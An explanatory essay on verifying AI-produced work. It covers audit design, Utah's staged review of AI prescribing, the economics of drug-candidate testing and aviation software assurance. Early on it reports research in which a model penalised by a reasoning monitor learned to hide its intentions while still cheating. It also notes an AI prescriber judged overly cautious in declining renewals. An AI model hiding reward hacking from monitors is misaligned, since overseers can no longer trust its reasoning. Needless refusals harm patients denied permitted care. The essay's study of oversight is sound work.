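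The argument against is that training rewards whatever passes the audit, including faults the auditor misses. Suppose a model makes 20 faults in 100 answers, and an auditor can detect 16 of them. If training removes 12 of those 16 and doesn't affect the 4 undetectable faults, the fault rate falls from 20% to 8%, but the auditor can now detect only half of the remaining faults. If the undetectable faults also triple because answers containing them take less work to produce, the true rate falls only to 16%, while the auditor sees a drop from 16% to 4%.

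In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. A model can easily reword its reasoning, but rewording won't help it pass a test that decompresses real scans, so training on results like those is more likely to remove faults than to hide them. A supplier can check whether training has removed faults by keeping one kind of audit out of it. If the model improves on the audits used in training but not on the one held back, it has learned to pass those audits rather than to avoid faults in general.

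### A simulation of audits in science

Much of the case for random audits is theoretical, and one of the most detailed tests is a simulation. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) models 100 laboratories that compete by publishing positive results. A laboratory that puts less effort into each study can do more studies but reports more false positives, meaning effects that don't exist. The laboratories with the most publications are the most likely to produce "child" laboratories that work the same way. Without audits, carelessness spread in 99.8% of runs until a test of a false idea had a 67% chance of a positive result, up from 5% at the start.

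Barnett and colleagues then added audits of randomly chosen laboratories that had published at least 50 papers. An audited laboratory closed if its false positive rate was in the worst third. Otherwise, it and its parent and child laboratories put more effort into their later studies. Auditing 1.35% of all papers prevented the collapse in 71% of runs, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

Auditing at the higher rate would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. That is about $8,700 per audited paper, or a month of an auditor's salary. But the paper's stated assumption is that one auditor covers ten papers a month, which would make the cost about a tenth as large.

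The results depend heavily on how laboratories respond. These variations all start from the version that audits about 1.35% of papers:

| Change to the simulation | Runs without a collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Audits never close a laboratory | 90% |
| Effort rises by 1 point after an audit instead of 5 | 100% |
| Effort rises by 10 points | 9% |
| Only the audited laboratory responds | 5% |
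| No laboratory responds | 0.4% |
| All laboratories start with less effort | 0% |

Closing bad laboratories achieved nothing by itself because too many others were ready to replace them. Large improvements backfired because a laboratory that slowed down too much lost out to faster rivals. Audits at this rate also couldn't rescue a field where work was already careless, and Barnett and colleagues admit that science may already be in that state.

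They also assumed that auditors could see a laboratory's true false positive rate. In a version where auditors could count only visible mistakes, false positives still fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, but results varied widely across runs. The simulation shows that auditing 1–2% of work could be enough if producers respond to the audits, but it isn't evidence that they would. An AI supplier is better placed to respond than a laboratory, because one correction to a model can improve the answers that all its customers receive. But a supplier that competes mainly on price faces the same pressure to be fast and careless.

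### Reducing the checks as evidence builds up

A buyer who regularly receives AI answers can check all of them at first and only a sample later. Nolla Health's pilot in Utah, announced in October 2026, follows this pattern. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and an AI system chooses from preapproved acne creams and other topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. From then on, physicians review only a sample.

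Accounts of the last stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), citing the company, describes monthly reviews of a 10% sample, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. ABC News also reports that the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move up a stage.

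The order makes sense because a review before the prescription goes out can prevent harm and a review soon afterwards can limit it, while a sample mainly shows whether the fault rate has changed. Later reviews are tolerable here because a patient can stop using a cream. The scan company could switch to later reviews only if it kept the original scans.

The requirements are less demanding than they may sound. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be 0.6%. Most of the reassurance comes from decades of experience with the medicines. A system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. One with a true rate of 96%, close to what Nolla reports from earlier cases, has a 21% chance of scoring below 95.

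Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, faces stricter limits. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The checks shrink to a monthly random sample only after Legion meets both thresholds.

But agreement with a physician isn't the same as being right. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In 97% of cases, either that physician or a second one agreed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Neither figure would meet Legion's first limit. Yet the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, reports that clinicians agreed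 with the AI as often as with each other. If so, even a perfect system might not reach 98% agreement with a single reviewer. A buyer should measure how often its own reviewers agree before setting a target.

These figures also come from the supplier's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation. Ordinary cases don't show how the system responds to someone who tries to fool it. The office reports in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that an outside team found possible weaknesses when it deliberately attacked Doctronic's system.

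### When to return to full checks

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published an inspection rule for factories in 1943. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are sound, then checks a random fraction, and returns to checking every item as soon as one of the sampled items is faulty. The table shows the long-run results for a buyer who requires 59 sound answers in a row and then checks one in ten. It assumes that every check is perfect and that the buyer replaces each faulty answer found with a sound one.

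| Supplier's fault rate | Share of answers checked | Share of accepted answers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 70% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 98% | 0.2% |

As long as a supplier's fault rate stays constant, no more than about 1.8% of accepted answers are faulty in the long run. The buyer doesn't need to know the rate, because a bad supplier rarely gets past the first stage.

If the buyer finds a fault in the sample, it should also go back and check earlier answers. If the sample is one in ten, each fault found suggests about nine more among the unchecked answers. The buyer should start with unchecked answers of the same kind that it has accepted since it last checked everything. A complaint or an accident should prompt the same checks. Legion's agreement provides for checks after incidents as well as regular samples, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew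 Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

When the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the old record no longer applies and full checks should start again. Spot checks are slow to reveal a new problem. If an update raised the fault rate from 1% to 10%, checking one answer in ten would catch the first fault after about 100 answers on average, and about nine other faulty answers would have been missed by then. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes in advance. In Nolla's agreement, any change to the approved methods needs written approval signed by all parties.

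Even a small adjustment to an AI system is a reason to restart the spot checks. Physicians judged that Doctronic's AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. A tuned system would approve cases that the old one refused, and the old agreement rate is weak evidence of how well it would handle them. To shorten the new round of checks, a buyer can first run the new version on old cases with known answers, but this catches only faults that show up in similar cases.

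Checking should also start over with each new kind of question. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, explains that Doctronic's full reviews cover the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A good record with blood-pressure pills therefore doesn't reduce the checks on antidepressants.

Under Dodge's rule, a company that buys five expensive answers a year would need almost 12 years to get 59 sound ones in a row. Its supplier will have replaced the model many times by then, so the company should expect to keep checking every answer.

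## Checking a proposed drug candidate

Suppose a small drug company pays $6,000 for an AI answer that names a single molecule. According to the answer, the molecule will block a protein involved in lung scarring, and patients who take it will keep more of their lung function. No certificate can settle the second prediction, because it is about what happens in human bodies. The company has to test the molecule on people, and the last of those tests will cost thousands of times as much as the answer did. But the company can decide which cheaper tests the molecule must pass first, and how much more computing to buy before those cheaper tests start.

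### From the computer to the clinic

The company first rescores the molecule with programs that the original search didn't use. These programs estimate how tightly it binds to the protein, whether it dissolves, and how fast the liver breaks it down. This is cheap, but the programs may make the same mistakes as the first model. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), an article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, describes an attempt to learn which chemical features make a compound bitter. The top-ranked features were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter and many also carry sugars, so the rings mostly indicated that a compound was a natural product. A second program trained on the same compounds would probably rank the rings highly too.

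Next, a chemist makes the molecule and a laboratory measures whether it binds to the protein. *Computational design of substrate selective inhibition* (2020) reports that 2 of 20 molecules chosen by computer worked against a demanding target. Laboratories that screen a chemical library without computer selection expect about 1 in 1,000 to work. To be a drug, a molecule that binds must also reach the right organ, stay there long enough and do no serious damage on the way. Tests in cells and then in animals check some of this.

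Trials in people have three phases. The trial sizes and durations in the table come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The pass rates for the trials and the final review are for 2014–2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The costs are only orders of magnitude, except for Phase III, where average costs in contracts from 2004 to 2012 ranged from $11.5 million for skin drugs to $52.9 million for pain drugs.

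| Check | What it tests | Rough cost and time | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Whether other programs make the same prediction | Up to hundreds of dollars, hours or days | The company sets the cut-off |
| Synthesis | Whether a chemist can make the molecule | Thousands of dollars, weeks | Depends on the design |
| Binding test | Whether it sticks to the protein | Hundreds of dollars, days | 1 in 10 in the 2020 experiment |
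| Cell tests | Whether it works in living cells without killing them | Thousands of dollars, weeks | Depends on the disease |
| Animal studies | Dose, organ damage, effect on a similar disease | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, months | Depends on the disease |
| Phase I | Safety and dose in 20–100 people | A few million dollars, several months | 47% |
| Phase II | Signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | $10–20 million, up to two years | 28% |
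| Phase III | Benefit and safety in 300–3,000 patients | $12–53 million, one to four years | 55% |
| Regulator's review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | About a year | 92% |

Multiplying the last four rates gives a 6.7% chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market. The FDA's figures for the three phases are about 70%, 33% and 25–30%, which multiply to 6–7%. The two sources give similar overall failure rates but differ on the stages at which drugs fail. Other estimates of the success rate are higher. Conter and Ion (2025) find that 8.3% of drugs get from the preclinical stage to approval, and Beasley's Reuters story *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (2026) gives around 12% for drug candidates.

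The estimated chance of approval depends more on the disease than on the choice of source. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the paper behind Norstella's figures, puts it at 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.5% for respiratory ones. The company with the lung molecule should start from 4.5%.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* estimates that developing one drug costs an average of $172.7 million in 2018 dollars, or $515.8 million including failures. Adding the cost of tying up the money for years raises this to $879.3 million. The first figure is like the price of one AI answer, and the second is like the cost per successful answer. Together they imply that two-thirds of the money is spent on drugs that fail. For cancer drugs, the share is 86%. These averages can mislead a small company because a few very expensive programmes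 pull them up. In a cost study described by Applied Clinical Trials (2025), the mean was always much higher than the median.

### Which test to run first

A candidate that must pass every test is rejected as soon as it fails one, so the company wants most failures to happen before the expensive tests. If the tests are independent, running them in ascending order of cost divided by probability of rejection is cheapest on average.

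To see why, take two tests that cost a and b and reject candidates with probabilities q and r. Starting with the first test costs a + (1 − q)·b on average, because the company pays for the second only if the candidate survives. The reverse order costs b + (1 − r)·a. Starting with the first test is therefore cheaper when a/q is less than b/r. In a longer series, swapping any two adjacent tests that break this rule saves money.

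Here is an illustrative example with three tests:

| Test | Cost | Probability of rejection | Cost divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 20% | $500 |
| B | $500 | 60% | $833 |
| C | $50,000 | 50% | $100,000 |

In this order, the company spends $100 on every candidate, $500 on the 80% that pass A, and $50,000 on the 32% that also pass B. That averages $16,500 per candidate, compared with about $50,300 in the reverse order. Either way, 16% of candidates pass all three tests, so each one that passes costs about $103,000 in this order and $314,000 in reverse. Swapping only A and B would add just $40 per candidate. The company therefore doesn't need precise estimates for its cheap tests, as long as it runs the expensive one last.

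Real tests are rarely independent, so the relevant probability for each test is the chance that it rejects a candidate that has passed the earlier ones. If B rejected everything that A rejects, running A first would save $100, the same amount it costs, so the company could just as well leave it out. Practical limits also override the rule. A chemist has to make the molecule before anyone can measure its binding, and a company short of time may pay to run two tests at once.

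The rule also treats every rejection as correct, which matters most late in the process. Some companies now simulate trials on virtual patients. Beasley reports that the start-up BioinvestGPT predicted in July 2026 that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would show no significant benefit. The real trial missed its goal in September. The firm got five of six such predictions right, which is encouraging but consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

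Suppose 55% of drugs entering Phase III succeed, and a simulation flags 80% of those that would fail and wrongly flags 20% of those that would succeed. A flagged drug then still has a 23% chance of working. If the trial costs $40 million and success is worth $1 billion, the company should still run the trial. It should skip the trial only if success is worth less than about $170 million. False alarms do far less harm at the start, when a rejected molecule costs $6,000 to replace.

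### How much computing a costly trial justifies

Suppose a stage costs $2 million per candidate and 10% of candidates succeed, so each success costs $20 million. If more computing raised the success rate to 11%, the company could spend $2.2 million per candidate and still pay $20 million per success. The extra percentage point is therefore worth up to $200,000 of computing per candidate, more than thirty times the price of the original answer. In general, raising the success rate from p to p′ justifies extra spending of up to

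C · (p′ − p) / p

where C is the cost of the stage. A costly check is therefore a reason to spend more on producing the answer, provided the extra money really improves the candidate's chances.

The company can't find that out from trial results. Telling an 11% success rate from a 10% one, by the usual statistical standards, takes nearly 15,000 candidates at each rate. At $2 million each, the comparison would cost about $60 billion. So the company has to rely on a cheaper measure of whether its computing is helping, such as how often its molecules bind.

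The stage that the improvement affects also matters. The illustration below uses assumed costs of $5 million for Phase I, $15 million for Phase II and $40 million for Phase III, with Norstella's pass rates as the baseline. Each change makes success in one phase about 1.6 times as likely.

| Change | Chance of approval | Trial spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | $260 million |
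| Phase I success rises from 47% to 75% | 10.6% | $232 million |
| Phase II success rises from 28% to 45% | 10.7% | $192 million |
| Phase III success rises from 55% to 88% | 10.7% | $163 million |

Improving the Phase I success rate saves the least because it sends more candidates into the expensive later trials, where most still fail. Using computation to predict whether a drug will help patients is worth much more than using it to predict whether they will tolerate the drug, but it is also much harder.

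If the computing produces more candidates instead of better ones, the company may gain nothing. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares this to fast cars queuing at a single toll booth. It reports that the venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who is optimistic about AI in biology, expects an abundance of candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems. Candidates still have to go through trials, which took longer in 2025, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

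### Better tests or more candidates

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) seeks to explain why drug research became less productive even as its tools became much more powerful. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

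Their explanation depends on predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation between candidates' scores on a test and their results in patients. In their model, each candidate has a score and a true quality, both following bell curves. The company keeps candidates whose score exceeds one threshold, and a candidate is good if its quality exceeds another. Screening more candidates lets the company set a higher score threshold. To keep only the best of 1,000, it sets the threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3 for the best of 100.

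If 1% of all candidates would succeed in patients, the model gives these shares of good candidates among those the company keeps:

| Correlation with results in patients | Keeping the top 1 in 1,000 | Keeping the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

With a correlation of 0.1, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, while raising the correlation to 0.2 doubles the success rate. Scannell and Bosley find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation matters more than a tenfold change in the number screened over much of the range they examine. Most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice, if they could measure it at all. Screening large numbers does help once the test is good. This is another case of the selection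 effect of a wide search, in which the correlation determines how much of a high score is real.

Several mediocre tests don't easily replace a good one. In one of their comparisons, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests that have correlations of 0.7, it takes 33 candidates to find a good one, and with three at 0.6 it takes 70. A larger share of the picks are also wrong. Adding a second test can even make the picks worse if it agrees closely with the first but predicts results in patients poorly. The lung company would run that risk if it ran two tests in a row on the same line of cells.

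Scannell and Bosley also suggest that the best tests fall out of use because they succeed. A good animal model of a disease leads to a cure, and researchers move on to diseases without a cure, which have poor models. This fits the history, but they offer it as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, because that would mean giving large numbers of candidates to people. When they replaced the bell curves with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different.

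Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* praises Scannell's work but attributes the decline mainly to the rising cost of clinical development. If that is right, cheaper trials would help more than better predictions. The two explanations are partly compatible, since two-thirds of the money goes on failures and more expensive trials make each failure more expensive. The result about correlations also holds whatever caused the decline, because it comes from the model's arithmetic. The choice is easier for a single company, because it has much more influence over which molecules enter trials than over what the trials cost.

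In a simulation called *DrugGym*, drug discovery programmes with enough money to make 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time. That rose to 73% when a model with reasonably informative scores first scored 20 molecules for every one tested. The simulation covered only discovery, before any patient is involved, and a company can get very good at finding molecules that pass its laboratory tests without getting any better at finding drugs that work in patients.

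### How AI-found drugs have done

AI-discovered drugs do well in Phase I trials and about as well as other drugs in Phase II, which is what one would expect if AI had improved the molecules but not the understanding of disease. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) examined the first wave, up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase I, 21 (88%) succeeded. Even with so few molecules, the true rate is probably above 68%. The historical norm is about half, according to ProMarket's discussion of the analysis.

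In Phase II the success rate was around 40%, close to the industry's usual rate by the same count. Fewer molecules had reached Phase II, so this figure is very uncertain. Four successes in ten trials, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from 12% to 74%. Detecting even a large improvement, from 28% to 45%, would take about 120 drugs in each group.

A newer comparison found similar results. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years for AI programmes at small drug companies, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had reached Phase III to compare. Roland considers the Phase II result encouraging because more of the AI programmes would have failed at that stage if AI were merely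 helping weak drugs pass Phase I. This is a reasonable argument, but the group was small and success rates for the industry as a whole haven't changed.

The Phase I advantage may also partly reflect which drugs companies choose to test and what they count as success. An abandoned drug doesn't always show that the science was wrong. Recursion dropped three candidates in May 2025 while cutting costs after a merger, and told Fortune (2025) that the decision was based on data. Outsiders can't easily tell how much money influenced it. By contrast, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS, which had a target identified by AI, failed to get past an early trial.

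*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that an article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and attributes much of the problem to cell data that is too sparse or messy to learn from. According to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

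### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best-tested drug so far for which AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) used one AI system to identify the protein TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason.

The Phase IIa trial, a small, early Phase II trial, gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. Side effects were mostly mild or moderate, though Particle.news' *AI-Designed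 Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* mentions several patients with liver injury.

A difference of about 119 mL is large for a disease in which patients normally get worse. But the trial split 71 patients into four groups, so each had only about 18 people. If we assume, for illustration, that individual changes have a standard deviation of 200 mL, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 250 mL. The highlighted dose was also the best of three, so its result probably overstates the benefit somewhat. And the trial lasted only 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years.

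Insilico announced the start of Phase III in July 2026 and gave the first patient a dose on 9 September. The trial compares rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. If results vary as much as they did in Phase IIa and the two groups are equal in size, the trial could measure the difference between them to within about 44 mL. It would then have roughly a 75% chance of detecting a benefit half as large as the one in Phase IIa. If the benefit shrank by 85%, as the median effect did in the cancer replications, the trial would probably not detect it.

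Before the trial's results are known, an outsider might start from the 55% average success rate for Phase III and lower it because the earlier trial was small and lung diseases are difficult to treat. The result will be informative about rentosertib, but it will add only one drug to AI's very short track record.

### What only trials can reveal

Early tests can show that a molecule binds to TNIK, but not that blocking TNIK helps people with scarred lungs, because cells in a dish don't have the disease and animals have at best something like it. In an interview with Lubroth, Scannell points out that around 90% of projects fail in people, even though nearly all of the failures had presumably worked well in the mice and cells used to test them.

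Trials can also miss rare harms. If 1,500 people take a drug in Phase III and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be 0.2%, which would mean 2,000 serious reactions among a million patients. Even a large trial can't reveal harm that takes ten years to appear, so regulators keep watching drugs after approval.

A regulator can't check what a company's computing achieved, even if the company argues that its candidate deserves a shorter route to approval because it spent a hundred times as much on computing as its rivals. Every company that asks for a shorter route believes its candidate is promising. The model's prediction isn't independent evidence of the benefit, because the model chose the molecule for its high predicted benefit. If the prediction is wrong, patients bear most of the harm, not the company.

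A long enough record of successes could change this. It would take 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the drugs a model recommends will fail in patients. No AI-found drug has yet completed the whole route. Even then, the record would apply only to similar diseases, and researchers would still need trials to find the right dose and the patients who benefit.

Regulators have reason to use predictions in smaller ways before that. Predictions could help choose the dose, or identify the patients most likely to respond so that a trial needs fewer people. The FDA has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, according to Roland. In autumn 2026, US health regulators also announced measures to speed up trials, and a federal official told Beasley that these might allow predictive AI to be used in clinical development. A faster trial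 would help the lung company more than another round of scoring, because waiting is expensive and only the trial can show whether the drug works.

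## Checking an engineering design

Engineers can predict a new machine's behavior much better than drug developers can predict a new molecule's effects, because the machine's parts follow laws that people have already measured. Engineers can therefore do more of the checking on a computer. But some machines must fail so rarely that no test could run long enough to confirm they meet that requirement.

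Suppose a maker of aircraft parts pays $60,000 for an AI's design of a flight-control unit. The unit consists of a circuit board, a chip and 10,000 lines of software, which together read the pilot's controls and move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. If the unit moves them wrongly at a bad moment, the aircraft could crash.

### From requirements to service

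The design has to pass five kinds of check before and after approval, and each misses faults that another can find.

| Step | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the requirements | Contradictions, forgotten conditions, vague demands | Hazards nobody thought of, and mistakes in the design itself |
| Independent recalculation | Wrong units, slips in arithmetic, parts that are too weak | Mistakes in the inputs that both calculations share |
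| Simulation | Bad interactions, including in conditions too dangerous to fly in | Effects that the model leaves out |
| Prototype tests | Heat, vibration, electrical interference, manufacturing problems | Rare failures and slow wear |
| Monitoring in service | Ageing, unusual weather, unexpected use | Nothing in principle, but passengers are already on board |

The requirements come first because every later step relies on them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, since no system can be dependable in all respects and conditions. For example, "the elevators respond reliably" is too vague to check, but an engineer can calculate and measure whether they reach the commanded angle within 0.4 seconds at any temperature from −40°C to 50°C. If the company forgets to specify what should happen when a sensor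 freezes, a design that malfunctions in ice can pass all the calculations.

Simulations also need checking against measurements. Suppose the model predicts that the elevators take 0.38 seconds, but a test rig measures 0.45, so the design fails a requirement it passed in simulation. The company can adjust the model to give 0.45, but then needs a new measurement to test whether the model can predict a result it wasn't adjusted to match. That measurement could be at −40°C, when hydraulic fluid is thicker. The company should take it on the chosen design, because a wide search may have picked that design only because the simulator's errors made it look good.

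### Checking by consequence

None of this depends on the $60,000. In aviation, the amount of checking depends on what a failure would do. LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools, describes how this works under ARP4754B, a guideline for developing aircraft systems. Before development starts, engineers work out how the system could contribute to dangerous failures and how badly each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. That severity determines a level, which then applies to the system's hardware and software.

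For software, the standard DO-178C lists objectives for each level, such as showing that the code meets its detailed requirements. Some objectives require independence, which Ansys, an engineering software company, defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. The numbers below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Some other tables list three fewer independent objectives at levels A to D.

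| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Above 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, says that an applicant using the standard should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level. The flight-control unit belongs at level A. The same circuit board would be at level E if it ran games on passengers' screens and a failure couldn't affect safety.

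From level C to level A, the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 10,000, but the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71. The number that need an independent checker rises from 8 to 33. As the stakes grow, aviation rules mostly require different people to do the checking and add few new kinds of check. Level A also requires much more thorough testing, so the number of objectives understates the extra work. Still, the slow growth in objectives resembles the budget formula, in which a loss ten times as large adds a fixed number of days.

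IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics in places such as factories, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). An engineer assigns the level based on how much risk a safety function has to remove. Suppose a press would crush someone once every 10 years without a safety switch, and the owner will accept one such accident in 50,000 years. The switch may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That puts it in SIL 3, which covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. For functions that work continuously, such as flight control, the levels limit dangerous failures per hour.

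### What testing can't show

If a unit fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives a t of about 3/λ, the failure-free hours needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ.

| Requirement | Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
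| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate the hours in the last row. Over 30 years it would fly 90 million hours. The demand isn't excessive, because even a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would give a 9% chance of at least one catastrophe from this unit in that time, and an aircraft has many units.

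Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around the problem and found none that worked. One was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% at the start of the record to 0.08% after five more fixes. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and waiting for the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Another was to run tests faster than real time, which helps only when a system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time until a failure appears is 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but more than a million years for one that receives ten a second, which is typical of flight control.

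They also considered having separate teams write three versions of the software and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, a majority would fail only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To rely on voting, the company would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

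Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer knew nothing about the software beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. For example, after a flawless 1,000-hour test, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours is 50%.

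A good record of earlier projects adds less confidence than people expect. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92% after ten successes, and 50% for an AI system that has never designed a flight-control unit.

Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept failure rates high enough to test or give up on proving reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing. Littlewood and Strigini add a third choice, designing the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite draft guidance for the UK nuclear industry that assessors should never assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needs separate protection. The aircraft company could add a simple mechanical backup. If the backup fails only once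 in 100,000 uses, and the two don't fail for the same reason, the unit's failure rate can be as high as 10⁻⁴ per hour. Testing on ten rigs could support that rate in about four months.

### What proof and design evidence can add

Engineers can examine the software inside the unit as well as test the unit from outside. If they can show that the software contains no dangerous fault, its failure rate is zero, and they don't need to run a 340,000-year test to measure it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call the strength of such a case the "probability of perfection", and say that good practice and proof are evidence of perfection rather than of a particular failure rate.

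The difference matters greatly over the life of a fleet. If the company could justify being 91% sure that the software has no catastrophic fault, the chance of any catastrophe from it would be at most 9%, however long the aircraft flew. The fleet of 1,000 would face the same risk over its life from software with a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. This comparison covers only the first accident. If the software does have a catastrophic fault, it could fail often, so the airline would have to ground the fleet until someone found the cause.

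It is harder to say whether anyone can justify 91%. A proof applies to a formal description of the product, which may differ from the real world. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Some engineers conclude that numerical targets for design faults are a waste of effort. Others defend standards that prescribe good practice instead, on the grounds that testing is impossible. DO-178C takes that approach. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, aviation guidance doesn't endorse any method for predicting software failure rates, since the results don't deserve enough confidence. But someone still has to decide whether the aircraft may fly, and following good practice doesn't show how likely the software is to fail.

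The best-documented proof of working software is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with each other). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, of which 9 went on general tools and libraries. That comes to $362 for each of its roughly 8,700 lines of C code. The paper estimates that a team repeating the work on a new kernel would need 6 person-years for the proof, or $127 a line including development. It compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a security certificate that offers less assurance.

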